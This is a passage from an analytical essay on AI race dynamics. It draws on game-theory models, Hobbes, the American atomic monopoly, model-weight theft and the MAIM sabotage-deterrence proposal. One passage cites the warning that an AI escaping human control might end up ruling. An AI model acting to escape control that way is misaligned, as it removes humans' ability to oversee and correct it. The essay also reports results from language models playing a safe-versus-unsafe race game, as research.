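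- A follower two steps behind the leader cannot catch up in time, so it drops out, and the leader finishes at the cheap pace.
- A follower one step behind can tie by sprinting, but only if the leader doesn't sprint too. In equilibrium, the follower drops out 60% of the time and sprints 40% of the time, while the leader goes slowly 60% of the time and sprints otherwise. The follower wins 12% of the time, and its expected profit is zero.
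- If the firms are level, both sprint.

The follower's sprint is a gamble like the one for 12 points, except that the follower must give up 6 to take it. The shorter the delay in seeing a rival's moves, the sooner the leader can respond, and as the delay approaches zero, any follower drops out. If this applies to AI, a follower that can hide its progress has more reason to stay in the race than one whose progress is visible to everyone.

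Other models give similar results. In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When they added uncertainty about research in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the follower stayed in the race but made less effort than the leader, and both tried harder as the gap narrowed. Grossman and Shapiro found the same pattern in a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987). Experiments provide some support too. In the laboratory patent races in Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), players who were tied made the most effort on average.

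This is compatible with the view that followers gamble, because a follower can do less research and still choose riskier research. Most of these papers are about how much a firm spends, while Cabral's are about how much risk it takes with what it spends. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987), the leader invests more, and the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that need the same effort on average.

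A follower will usually give up when staying in the race is expensive and even a lucky result would leave it behind, and gamble when luck could put it in front and failure would be little worse than losing without gambling. Cutting corners on safety is an unusual gamble because it can save money as well as time. The expense that drives a follower out of a patent race may therefore do little to stop a follower in AI from taking risks, at least while it can still afford to compete.

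### Capable but frustrated followers

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, put both responses into one model of two states competing over a dangerous technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level in any period. It can deploy the technology now or wait until it knows more. Deploying close to the limit of its knowledge gives a state a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that harms both. A state at the top level can deploy without risking a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing reduces it by e, the enmity between the states, which is less than 1.

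The follower's choice depends on its capability. Suppose that it will certainly lose if it waits, and that it counts losing as a harm of e and a disaster as a harm of 1. It can instead make one attempt with its current technology, which wins 30% of the time, causes a disaster 10% of the time and otherwise fails harmlessly, after which the follower loses anyway. The expected harm of the attempt is 0.1 + 0.6e, so it is better than waiting if e is above 0.25. If the technology were worse and won only 5% of the time, with the same risk of disaster, e would have to be above 0.67. If it could not win at all, no level of enmity below 1 would make the attempt worthwhile.

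Stafford and colleagues prove a result of the same form for their full model, under certain conditions on the risks and the speed of progress. They multiply enmity by the chance that an attempt with the less advanced technology ends the race. If the product is high enough, the follower deploys a technology it barely understands. If it then catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better, and the overall risk of disaster falls. If the product is lower but not negligible, the follower holds back while it is behind, and the risk rises when it catches up.

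Stafford and colleagues compare the situation to the end of a running race. Runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught, and runners who are far behind accept that they have lost. Those a little closer to the leader are the most likely to cheat, because they can win only by cutting a corner. Enmity between the competitors matters as well as the distance between them. Stafford and colleagues think it unlikely that the United Kingdom would give up safety to catch up with a new American weapon, but that Russia might.

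In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower with no chance of winning holds back, because a failed attempt can cause a disaster without bringing victory any closer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such a follower keeps racing because it can do no harm unless it wins. I expect real AI development to fall somewhere between the two, since some accidents require a system more powerful than anyone else's and others do not.

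The follower's recklessness can also make the leader more reckless. When a disaster would harm both states, the leader may deploy earlier to end the race before the follower causes one. The leader loses this motive if accidents mainly harm the state responsible, but Stafford and colleagues find that the follower still gambles under similar conditions.

Making the technology safer can raise the overall risk of disaster. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, the follower can hold back as long as deploying at the limit of its knowledge carries a disaster risk of more than about 17%. If safety research brings that risk slightly below this level, the follower deploys and the overall risk rises, though larger safety improvements do reduce it.

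The model seems to imply that outsiders should either help a frustrated follower catch up or help the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading it so literally, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, higher enmity never makes the race safer, whereas a change in the gap between leader and follower can raise or lower the risk.

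### People in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they are behind. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

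The player in front at the end won 100 units, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% cap had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers could not suffer a setback and kept their earnings from each round.

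Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to play more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict their behaviour. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both the 60% and 90% caps, and 64% of the time under the 10% cap, which the researchers added later.

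The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048). For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, being one step further behind would raise that to about 57%. When the regression left out players' first-round choices, the estimate fell to 0.238 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113).

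The effect of a player's position also depended on the previous moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The opponent's last move had a larger and more consistent effect than position. After an opponent's Unsafe move, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. Retaliation, or fear of a rival who is speeding up, explains these players' behaviour better than their position does.

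*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that winners in the same data were also less safe than losers, by 16 percentage points on average. Unsafe moves are faster and help players win, so the difference doesn't mean that being ahead made people reckless. Position is therefore hard to interpret, because many of the players in front were inclined to choose Unsafe from the start.

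Under the experiment's rules, falling behind should have made players much more likely to choose Unsafe. A player who is certain to lose faces no setback risk and earns 1.4 units more in every round by choosing Unsafe, so it has no reason to choose Safe. The measured effect was modest, which suggests that people did not follow this logic closely or that few of them thought they had already lost. The experiment also provides little evidence about shared disasters, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

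### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so 83% of the time. People chose it 56% of the time. People differed widely from one another, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

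The models responded differently to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% of the time when it was last. When the prompt described its company's executive as strongly inclined to take risks, leaders chose Unsafe more often than players in last place, at 63% against 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal and the winners' recklessness in the human data have the same cause, which is that frequent Unsafe moves put a player in front. Position made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-nano, which chose Unsafe 84% of the time in the lead and 87% of the time in last place.

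The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but identified the current state of the race only 37% of the time. A model with that weakness would often fail to identify whether it was behind, so its choices would be weak evidence of how a follower responds to its position.

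## The view that a leader will use its advantage to dominate

A leader could also use its lead to prevent any rival from threatening it again. In most models of AI races, developers can get ahead of one another but cannot attack, whereas the people Hobbes describes can subdue each other, as can states. If a large lead in AI gives a country power over its rivals, the country has to decide whether to use that power before it fades.

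### Irresistible power

Everyone in Hobbes's state of nature has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. This right is only a liberty, meaning that a person does no wrong by trying to rule, but nobody has to let him. People have reason to give the right up because, among equals, acting on it leads to a war that nobody can win. In chapter 15 of *De Cive*, Hobbes points out that a man so powerful that "all of them with joined forces could not have resisted him" would have had no reason to give up his right to rule. Chapter 31 of *Leviathan* repeats the argument.

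The test is demanding, because a party that could beat each rival separately might still fail it. It is close to what writers on AI call a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the others could not resist the leader even if they combined.

Hobbes's conclusions from equality would no longer hold if one party had irresistible power. That party would be secure, and the others would lose hope. Hobbes says that a weaker person who despairs of resisting "cannot but yield to the stronger". Irresistible power would also give the strong party a right to rule, which nobody otherwise has by nature.

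The first chapter of *De Cive* describes a less extreme case, in which a conqueror has beaten someone who could recover. Hobbes compares them to a healthy man and a sick one, or an adult and a child. He says the conqueror may demand a guarantee of the loser's future obedience, and that nothing is more absurd than to release a weak opponent and so "make him at once both an enemy and a strong one".

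Hobbes moves from this conqueror to irresistible power in a single paragraph. But the conqueror acts from fear, because sick people recover and children grow up, while a ruler whom nobody could ever resist has nothing to fear. A developer a year ahead of its rivals is in the conqueror's position, and most arguments for dominance in AI rely on the conqueror's reasoning.

*Leviathan* applies similar reasoning to rulers. In chapter 11, Hobbes says that kings "whose power is greatest" still try to secure it, by laws at home or wars abroad, because people cannot be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more. In chapter 17, he adds that cities and kingdoms enlarge their dominions for their own security, and weaken their neighbours by force or by secret means. He also says that no fixed number of people makes a group safe, since its safety depends on how it compares with the enemy it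 fears. A leader with a growing rival therefore can't make itself safe by reaching a particular level of strength.

### Why no human being has it

Hobbes mentions a man of irresistible power only to suppose what would follow if one had existed. He attributes such power to God alone and uses it to explain why God may rule and afflict people without their consent. The frailty of human bodies is one reason no human could have it.

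Another reason is that most of a person's power, as Hobbes describes it, is other people's power. *Hobbes and the Question of Power* (Field, 2014) argues that Hobbes reached this view in *Leviathan*, after earlier treating power as natural faculties such as strength and knowledge. A king relies on soldiers, guards and judges to overpower criminals, and each of them obeys partly because he expects the others to. Hobbes wrote in *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people".

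On this account, the people who make a ruler powerful could also resist him. His dependence on them also gives him a reason to look after them. Hobbes argues in chapter 19 of *Leviathan* that no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor or weak.

Advanced AI could weaken that dependence. A government whose machines did the work of soldiers, officials and researchers would need fewer people to believe in it. It would be closer to irresistible power than any king has been and have less reason to care about the people it ruled. But it would then depend on its machines to obey. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a state with a decisive advantage could turn the anarchy between states into a hierarchy. They warn that an AI that escaped human control might end up at the top.

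### Conquest as a way out of the state of nature

Hobbes did not think domination was always worse than a balance of power. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, he says that conquest can found a commonwealth and gives the conqueror the same rights over his subjects as a sovereign they chose. In both cases people submit out of fear, either of one another when they choose a sovereign or of the conqueror himself.

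The victor gains this authority only if the defeated promise obedience in return for their lives and physical liberty. Hobbes thinks the promise is binding even though they made it out of fear. A captive in chains has made no such promise and may justly kill his captor. Once people have submitted, their duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

If one country gained a decisive advantage in AI and offered the others safety in return for obedience, Hobbes would probably advise them to accept. He says people who are plainly too weak to defend themselves may flee or submit, whichever seems best to them. Someone who accepts his case against endless war between equals can therefore also argue that, when two parties are unequal, the stronger should finish the war and rule.

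The weaker parties would take a large risk, because nobody could make the ruler keep its side of the bargain. Hobbes accepts the same risk with every sovereign because he thinks perpetual war is worse. But his sovereigns need their subjects, whereas a ruler whose power came mainly from machines might not.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume considers what the strong owe the weak. He imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thinks that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no property we were bound to respect.

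This follows from his view that the rules of justice exist because they are useful to people who can help or harm one another. He says that where one side can simply command, the relationship is not a society, because a society requires some degree of equality.

For both Hobbes and Hume, what happens to the weak depends on the character of the strong. Hobbes gives a party too strong to resist the right to rule, while Hume holds that the weak have no claims of justice against such a party and can rely only on its kindness. Hume also notices that Europeans' superiority over the peoples he calls Indians tempted them to wrongly imagine that they were dealing with creatures unable to resist, and to abandon justice and even humanity. A leading AI developer could make the same mistake about rivals that were behind it but far from helpless.

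### Order without fighting

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein model a society in which the strong take what they want. They rank everyone by strength. A stronger person can take things from a weaker one without losing anything, and the weaker one doesn't resist. An allocation is an equilibrium if nobody can take something he prefers to what he has.

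Suppose A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C. They share an island with an orchard, a beach and a cave, and none of them can hold more than one place.

| | Order of preference | Gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A (strongest)** | Orchard, beach, cave | Orchard |
| **B** | Orchard, beach, cave | Beach |
| **C (weakest)** | Beach, orchard, cave | Cave |

A has the orchard, the place it likes best. B would prefer the orchard but cannot take it from A, and C would prefer A's or B's place but can take neither, so nobody moves. If C had started in the orchard, A would have taken it, and the three would have ended up in the same places. No other allocation is stable, and none would make one of them better off without making another worse off.

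Hobbes's rivals fight because each hopes to win. In the jungle, a strict ranking of strength produces order without a government or a battle, because everyone knows who would win.

The order depends on some generous assumptions. If B and C could form a confederacy, they might drive A out of the orchard. If taking things required effort or risk, A might leave some of them alone. The limit on how much each person can hold protects the weak. Without it, A could take the whole island, and that would be an equilibrium too. A person can eat only so much fruit, but a company or state that uses AI to run factories and laboratories could use far more resources.

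It is doubtful whether this is peace in Hobbes's sense. Nobody in the jungle is ready to fight, so under a literal reading of his definition there is no war. But C keeps the cave only because nobody stronger wants it. If C planted a garden there and B came to prefer it to the beach, B would take it. C therefore has no reason to plant anything, and the loss of any reason to work is one of the miseries Hobbes blames on war. C has also promised nothing in return for protection, so C is closer to Hobbes's captive than to a subject.

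The ranking in the model never changes, but a follower in AI may catch up. If A expected B to overtake it next year, A would have a reason to cripple B now, even while enjoying the orchard.

### The case for a decisive lead in AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to bring enormous military power. For example, an AI might locate a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter anyone. He feared that an authoritarian government with such power could make its rule permanent.

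Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead of China. Rendall and colleagues report that he also thought a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" part of it, if necessary, to spend more time on safety. The United States could then use its strength to negotiate and oversee an international safety regime.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve military superiority, while offering to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. In the same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

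More recent statements of the goal are blunter and include less explanation. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's aim of "global AI dominance", set out in its 2025 action plan. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". In September, President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The speakers assume that it matters a great deal who comes first, but they don't say what the winner should do to the losers, so their statements are weaker evidence of a plan to dominate than their tone suggests.

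### Believing oneself to be the safer party

A developer that does not want to rule anyone may still want to win because it distrusts its rival's precautions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) expresses this motive in a formula.

Two parties are close to being able to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the winner gains V while the loser gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each party D. If a party believes that its own system would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with probability π_rival, then:

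- Leading is worth π_self·V − (1 − π_self)·D − I.
- Following is worth −(1 − π_rival)·D.
- Leading is therefore better than following by π_self·V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

If both parties are equally safe, the last term is zero and D disappears from the comparison. The catastrophe is then equally likely whoever deploys, so however terrible it would be, it gives neither party a reason to let the other go first. If a party thinks it is safer than its rival, the last term, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is positive.

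Suppose V = 10, D = 100 and I = 1, and a party rates its own safety at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8. Leading is worth 9 − 10 − 1 = −2, and following is worth −20. The party expects to lose by deploying, but to lose much more if its rival deploys. If neither deployed, both would get 0.

The table shows how the comparison changes under other assumptions. Its last two rows use Tan's more general payoffs, in which the winner can share the prize.

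| Belief or arrangement | Leading | Following | Advantage of leading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both 0.9 safe | −2 | −10 | 8 |
| Self 0.9, rival 0.8 | −2 | −20 | 18 |
| Self 0.9, rival 0.8, catastrophe ten times worse | −92 | −200 | 108 |
| Self 0.9, rival 0.8, prize split equally | −6.5 | −16 | 9.5 |
| Both 0.9 safe, prize split equally | −6.5 | −5.5 | −1 |

The third row is the most troubling. A party that fears catastrophe more has a stronger reason to deploy first, provided it thinks its rival is less safe. In this example, removing that incentive requires both splitting the prize and making the rival equally safe. If they only split the prize, the party still wants to keep a dangerous technology out of the rival's hands, and if the rival only becomes equally safe, the prize is still worth winning. This is an argument for sharing safety research with a rival as well as the profits.

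The premium depends on what each party believes, and two rivals can each believe that they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong. If Hobbes was right that nearly everyone thinks himself wiser than most, such mistakes will probably be common. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who have all justified competing at the frontier partly by the danger of leaving it to others.

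The formula also assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if the party does not. If the probability is q, waiting is worth −20q, which is better than −2 whenever q is below 10%. So a party can want to go first without being sure of its rival's intentions, but it does need to think the threat is real and close.

A secure leader, by contrast, can use extra time to make its system safer. With these numbers, deployment breaks even once the probability of safety reaches about 0.918. If safety improves with research time at a diminishing rate, as Tan assumes, going from 0.9 to 0.918 adds only about 9% to the research time the party has already spent. Tan accepts that a leader able to verify that its rival was far behind would stop rushing and put safety first. But a follower that learned through verification that it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

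The saviour premium therefore does not explain well why a developer with a very large lead would press on. It better explains cases where the lead is narrow, or large but about to disappear.

### Whether winning would settle the matter

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race for superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The race seems necessary on the assumption that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, but that prospect also gives the country's rivals a strong reason to go to war before superintelligence arrives. A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state might also be too powerful for its makers to control. If they did control it, the few people in charge could use it against their own country's democracy.

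Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, so their problem is convincing each other that they will hold back. Tan disagrees, at least for a race that has already begun. He cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which cooperation is stable if the harm from a misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first. He argues that this model describes the choice before a race starts, whereas in his own model each party already expects the other to deploy. The disagreement depends more on whether the two sides can still observe and influence each other's plans than on the size of the catastrophe.

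Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work even if the United States stayed ahead. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States built superintelligence. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its terms, or disarm it without unbearable losses. The United States would also have to want a safety regime, and they say the current administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, and that American talk of a race might persuade it to start.

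In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would allow the winner to dominate the losers completely, partly because spies could steal the technology and make the advantage short-lived. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures might protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligent opponent would struggle to overcome. Inventions also don't change a balance of power until factories produce them and armies adopt them.

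If these doubts are right, the leader gets less from winning and the follower loses less. In Tan's terms, the follower keeps a share of the prize without any agreement to share it. But the leader might not know this in advance. A government that wrongly believed superintelligence would be decisive would have the same reasons to race as one that was right.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. It did not attack its hostile rival during those years, although it expected its monopoly to end and so was in much the same position as Hobbes's conqueror.

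When only the United States had atomic weapons, some Americans thought it should be ready to use that advantage to stop rivals from acquiring them. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that if the country were ruthlessly realistic, it would not allow any power outside its firm alliances to make or possess atomic weapons. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, by threatening war if necessary.

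The American government tried negotiation. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country. No country could veto the punishment of a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and refused to give up its veto over punishments.

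Many Americans saw the Baruch Plan as a generous offer to give up a monopoly. The Soviet government saw it as a demand to stop building a bomb while its rival kept its bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. The plan also resembles the security that Hobbes told conquerors to demand from opponents who were still weak, but it failed because the Soviet Union was strong enough to refuse.

An American atomic attack on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s would probably not have produced a quick victory. *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), by the historian David Alan Rosenberg, reports that the United States had nine atomic bombs in July 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in July 1948. None was assembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that bombing 70 Soviet cities, as the existing plan proposed,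 would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself force a Soviet surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

So the monopoly was a large technological lead but not a decisive advantage. In Hobbes's terms, American leaders could still see a power great enough to endanger them, or at least their allies.

American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949, American intelligence judged that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. The Soviets tested one the following month. A leader that expects its lead to last has less reason to strike, and the United States did not learn of its mistake until its monopoly was over.

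Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test, when the United States still had far more bombs. In August 1950, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, suggested in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned the speech, and President Truman said in a broadcast a week later that Americans did not believe in preventive war. NSC 68, a major policy paper from that spring, had already rejected the idea on the grounds that an attack would probably not force a surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

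Because both reasons weighed against an attack, we can't tell from this case how much the moral one would have counted if an attack had promised an easy victory. The case is still evidence against the prediction that a leader will strike whenever its lead is large and temporary. A lead in AI might tempt a government more, because AI systems, unlike bombs, can help design their successors. AI might also offer ways to disable a rival without killing millions of people, which would leave a leader with fewer reasons to hold back.

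## The view that the weaker side can still threaten the stronger

During the American atomic monopoly, the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, but its army could still have advanced into western Europe. On the fourth view, a leading AI developer could likewise be years ahead and still have rivals able to ruin it by other means.

Hobbes argues that a weak man can kill a strong one by stealth or with allies, so developers with very different capabilities could still be equal in his sense. Whether they are depends on what the weaker developer could do to the stronger one and what it would lose by doing it.

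### The paradox of power

A weaker party may also try harder. In *The Paradox of Power*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991) argues that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Heley (2022) sets out the equations behind this argument in a short guide with the same title.

Two parties each divide their resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool. In the simplest version, each party's share of the pool equals its share of the total resources used for fighting. A party that moves one unit from production to fighting gets a larger share of a smaller pool.

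Suppose A has 120 units and B has 80. In equilibrium, each spends 50 on fighting, so A produces 70, B produces 30, and each takes half of the combined 100. If B spends 50, A would get 48.9 by spending 40, 50 by spending 50 and 49.1 by spending 60. B's calculation is the same, because the size of the pool depends on their combined resources of 200, regardless of who supplied them. As long as each has at least 50 units, they end up with equal amounts.

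If A has 160 units and B has 40, B can't put 50 into fighting, so it puts in all 40 and produces nothing. A's best reply is to put in about 49.4. B then takes 45% of a pool of 110.6, or about 49.4 units, which is more than it started with.

B does not always gain in this way. In the first example, it could have produced 80 units in peace but gets only 50 from the conflict. The paradox is about relative position, and B's improves because it loses 30 units while A loses 70.

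The parties get equal shares of the output whenever A has no more than three times B's resources. Beyond that, B's share of the output is the square root of its share of the resources. A party with 5% of the resources gets 22% of the output, and one with 1% gets 10%.

These results depend on how decisive the conflict is, meaning how much an advantage in fighting effort improves a party's results. In the general model, A's share is F_A^m / (F_A^m + F_B^m), where F_A and F_B are the amounts each party puts into fighting and m measures decisiveness. The examples so far use m = 1. At m = 2, a party that puts in twice as much as its rival gets four times as much of the pool. The table shows the results for 160 units against 40 as m rises.

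| Decisiveness (m) | A's fighting effort | B's fighting effort | B's share of output | A's final income | B's final income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49.4 | 40 | 45% | 61.1 | 49.4 |
| 2 | 60.5 | 40 | 30% | 69.2 | 30.3 |
| 4 | 61.2 | 40 | 15% | 83.5 | 15.3 |

B owns 20% of the resources. When m is above about 3.2, B gets less than 20% of the output and the paradox disappears. The largest resource ratio at which the parties still end up exactly equal also falls, from 3:1 at m = 1 to 1.5:1 at m = 4.

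In *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of this literature, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) explain that a high m can represent a conflict in which luck matters little. They knew of no attempt to estimate such formulas from real conflicts, so nobody can look up m for a struggle between AI developers.

The model also favors B by assuming that everything A produces can be captured. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a variant in which one side has an advantage, as a defender often does. If equal spending on fighting gave A 90% of the pool in the earlier case of 120 against 80 with m = 1, A would spend only 25 in equilibrium and B would spend 75, but A would get three quarters of the output. B would still fight harder, but this would no longer help it much. If A could protect its output completely, B would have no reason to fight for it.

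The weaker side's determination matters most when the stronger side's gains are easy to take and extra strength brings little extra success. Both conditions could hold in some parts of AI but not in others.

### Why states are harder to kill

Hobbes thought his argument worked differently for states. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he compares kings to gladiators, with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. He adds that this posture of war does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government, because kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects". A farmer behind a guarded frontier, for example, can still expect to harvest what he plants.

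Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, finds a deeper difference in that states are less vulnerable than people. He cites the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who pointed out that a person has to sleep, falls ill and grows old, whereas a state can keep up a defence that doesn't depend on any one member. He also cites the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that war is never a single blow and that a defeated state may recover.

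States are also unequally vulnerable. Great powers have been safer than small ones, and islands have at times been safer than countries with land frontiers. Bull thinks this inequality was a basic condition of the order that developed between states. If he is right, rivalry between states was tolerable partly because Hobbes's premise of equality did not apply to them.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) that nuclear weapons make the states that have them equal in the way Hobbes thought people are, since each can destroy the others. Some writers then argued that if equal vulnerability gives individuals a reason to submit to a government, it should give nuclear states a reason to submit to a world government. The philosopher Gregory Kavka examined this reasoning in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987) and called it the Nuclear World Government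 Argument.

Bull doubts both the premise and the conclusion. He argues that the spread of nuclear weapons had not made states equally vulnerable, since most could not destroy every other state at will. Where states had become more vulnerable, they had not moved towards a world government, and many people thought mutual deterrence made life without one safer than before. Fear of death had kept the nuclear powers armed against each other instead of leading them to submit to a common government.

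Hobbes never proposed a world sovereign. *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (Grewal, 2016) argues that Hobbes could easily have imagined one, because the idea was as old as Rome, and that he expected a well-governed state to be less inclined to attack its neighbours. *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought* (Jaede, 2015) suggests that an artificial equality of power could keep states largely at peace, the opposite of the effect that natural equality has on individuals.

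Even if a follower can still hurt the leader, the two may not fight. In Hobbes's argument about individuals, equal vulnerability leads to war, since the first to strike may win outright. Between nuclear powers, it has encouraged restraint, because a country that strikes first can expect retaliation. Whether vulnerability leads AI developers to fight or to hold back depends on whether striking first is more likely to bring outright victory or retaliation.

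### Stealing and copying the leader's work

The follower's quietest option is to steal the leader's technology. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb, partly because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed designs to Soviet intelligence. Espionage was one reason the American monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected.

In AI, the most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training and that determine how the model behaves. Training may cost an enormous amount, but a thief who copies the resulting file can run the model without paying for the research or the training. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights, including bribing staff and breaking in through software. They thought no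 developer could yet protect itself against the most determined efforts of the most capable states.

A developer that steals a model still needs enough chips to run it, and does not gain the judgement of the people who made it. If the leader trains a better model six months later, the thief has to steal again or fall behind. Stealing the research methods too would help for longer, but some of that knowledge is not written down.

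A follower can also copy a model without breaking into the leader's systems. In a method called distillation, it puts a very large number of questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. But the copy learns only from the original's outputs, and the follower can distill only models it can use.

The leader could stop most copying by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose the income from selling them. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, a lead is valuable because it earns money for as long as it lasts. If the follower can learn how to catch up from the models the leader sells, the lead is worth less than that income suggests. The paradox of power assumes that the stronger party's output can be captured. That assumption fits a company that sells access to its models better than it fits a secret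 government project.

Theft and copying narrow the gap without harming the leader's systems, so they threaten its profits and its hope of dominance more than its survival. They also make a lead hard to keep. A leader that slows down to do safety work, as the first view recommends, gives more time to thieves, who may have no interest in the safety work.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage comes closer to what Hobbes meant by secret machination, since it destroys something the leader has. Training a frontier model requires large data centers, with power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to hide. An attacker could damage these, or tamper with the software or training data so that the model fails.

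*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a state that is close to building AI powerful enough to dominate the others. Its rivals would be at its mercy if it succeeded, and all the states might suffer if it lost control of the system. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it is finished, first by covert sabotage and, if that fails, by open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. A state that expects this response has little to gain from bidding for dominance, so it holds back. The three think states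 are already in this position, whether or not those states have noticed. To make the situation more stable, they recommend that states tell one another how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

If this view is right, a follower with much weaker AI can still prevent the leader from winning. It only needs to be able to break the leader's system, even if it can't build one as good.

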